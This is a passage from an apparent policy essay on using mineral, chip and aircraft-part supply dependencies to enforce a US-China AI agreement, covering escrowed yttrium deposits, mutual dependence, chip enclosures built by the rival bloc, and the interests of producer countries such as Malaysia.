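The parties could reduce these errors by responding to an alarm with an inspection and suspending a state's supplies only if it turns the inspectors away. A state that did so could still claim that the inspectors wanted to spy.

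Timing is harder to fix. If suppliers stopped shipping minerals and chips on the same day, car factories would probably close first, and not only in the offending country, while the offender's AI data centres would keep running. During the 2025 magnet shortage, some European car-parts makers had to stop production lines, according to their trade association, although the dispute was mainly between the United States and China. Ending access to rented computing could interrupt a training run, if the offender was using rented computing for it.

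A buyer would also worry that China might suspend supplies without any finding of a breach. China could place a deposit of minerals in a neutral country, which the inspectorate would release to buyers only if that happened. A year of American yttrium purchases at the old rate of 42 tonnes a month is about 500 tonnes. That amount would cost China roughly $4.5 million at its domestic price but be worth about $580 million at the European price of November 2026. As long as both sides trusted whoever controlled the deposit, it would make China's promise more believable without weakening the penalty for a real breach.

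### Dependence kept on purpose

A third approach needs no tribunal. The United States would stay partly dependent on Chinese minerals and China on foreign chips and machines, and each would know that it could lose both the agreement and its supplies if it committed a serious breach. This would work only if both remained vulnerable for years and each believed that the other would accept some harm to punish it.

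The best evidence that supply could be tied to an AI agreement comes from October 2025. China announced its widest mineral controls and Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff, but both backed down within three weeks. Each side could see how much the other could hurt it. But this was a trade war, and a government might accept much greater losses if it thought that leadership in AI was at stake.

Mutual dependence may also protect a party that cheats. If the United States caught China in a secret training run and stopped selling it chips, China could retaliate by cutting off yttrium and magnets. Washington might then decide that punishing the breach was not worth the retaliation, and Beijing could reason the same way about an American breach. Governments often use such deterrence to prevent embargoes, but the agreement would need embargoes as its penalty.

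It does not reliably prevent them either. In May 2026 The Asia Group described an American freeze on new tariffs and export controls against China, though it was unclear whether Washington had promised to continue it. In November the United States tightened its chip controls anyway.

Neither government wants to stay dependent. Bessent described American policy after the Shenzhen meeting as "We just need to de-risk." The Carnegie Endowment says China aims to rely less on foreign markets while making other countries rely more on China. A promise to stay dependent would be hard to defend in Washington, where both parties support new mines and refineries, and even harder in Beijing, where self-reliance has been official policy for decades.

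Supporters could reply that the dependence will last for some years whatever the governments want, and that an agreement only needs to use that time. They could also point out that China needs American aircraft engines and parts as well as chips. After the May summit, Chinese officials paired their order for Boeing aircraft with an American commitment to keep supplying both. An embargo on parts could start grounding airliners within months, while a chip embargo might take years to have its full effect. American engine makers need yttrium for their coatings, so a long Chinese yttrium embargo could eventually leave China's own airlines short of engines.

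Aarne and Petrie suggest a more precise form of dependence, although they propose it as a way to build trust. Each bloc would make the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other bloc's AI chips, so each would have a reason to make the enclosures hard to break into. Alternatively, every chip could carry two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs did not match. If one bloc stopped delivering these parts, the other could not add approved AI chips, but its car and engine factories would not be affected.

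No input discussed so far would affect AI so directly while doing so little harm to other industries. But the parts do not exist yet, and inspectors from both blocs would need to monitor the factories that made them. A state with its own chip industry could also leave the agreement and build chips without the enclosures. Aarne and Petrie assume that some form of retaliation would deter this, so even their design depends on another penalty.

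### Countries outside the bargain

Restrictions on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML are part of the pressure on China, while European carmakers need Chinese magnets. In October 2025, after the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories and left carmakers short of simple chips. Beijing promised to let the exports resume as part of its truce with Washington, so two other governments settled a European problem. European governments could reasonably ask for a vote on any penalty under an AI agreement that would stop their factories or cost ASML sales.

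The United States is restricting chip access for some of the countries whose help it needs to escape China's controls on minerals. On the trip that produced the October truce, Trump signed critical-minerals agreements with Malaysia and Thailand. A year later, both are among the five countries whose companies need licences for advanced American chips. The American company USA Rare Earth depends on a mine in Brazil, which is also one of the five, and Lynas separates its heavy rare earths in Malaysia. These countries could ask for chips in return for their minerals, which would be a smaller version of the exchange between China and the United States.

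China also needs foreign mines. Mistreanu found that tungsten processors in the southern city of Ganzhou now buy ore from Africa and Cambodia because local deposits are running down. A producer country can therefore often sell to both powers and would lose by joining either one's embargo.

These countries also benefit from the distrust that an AI agreement would try to reduce. High prices and fear of Chinese embargoes make their new mines and refineries worth financing. If China guaranteed its supplies in a standing exchange, prices outside China would fall and some of those projects would fail, as Molycorp did after 2011. If the two powers chose to stay dependent on each other, they would need less from everyone else. A government such as Malaysia's, which bans exports of unprocessed rare earths hoping to attract refineries, would want long-term purchase contracts or reliable access to chips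 before it supported either plan.
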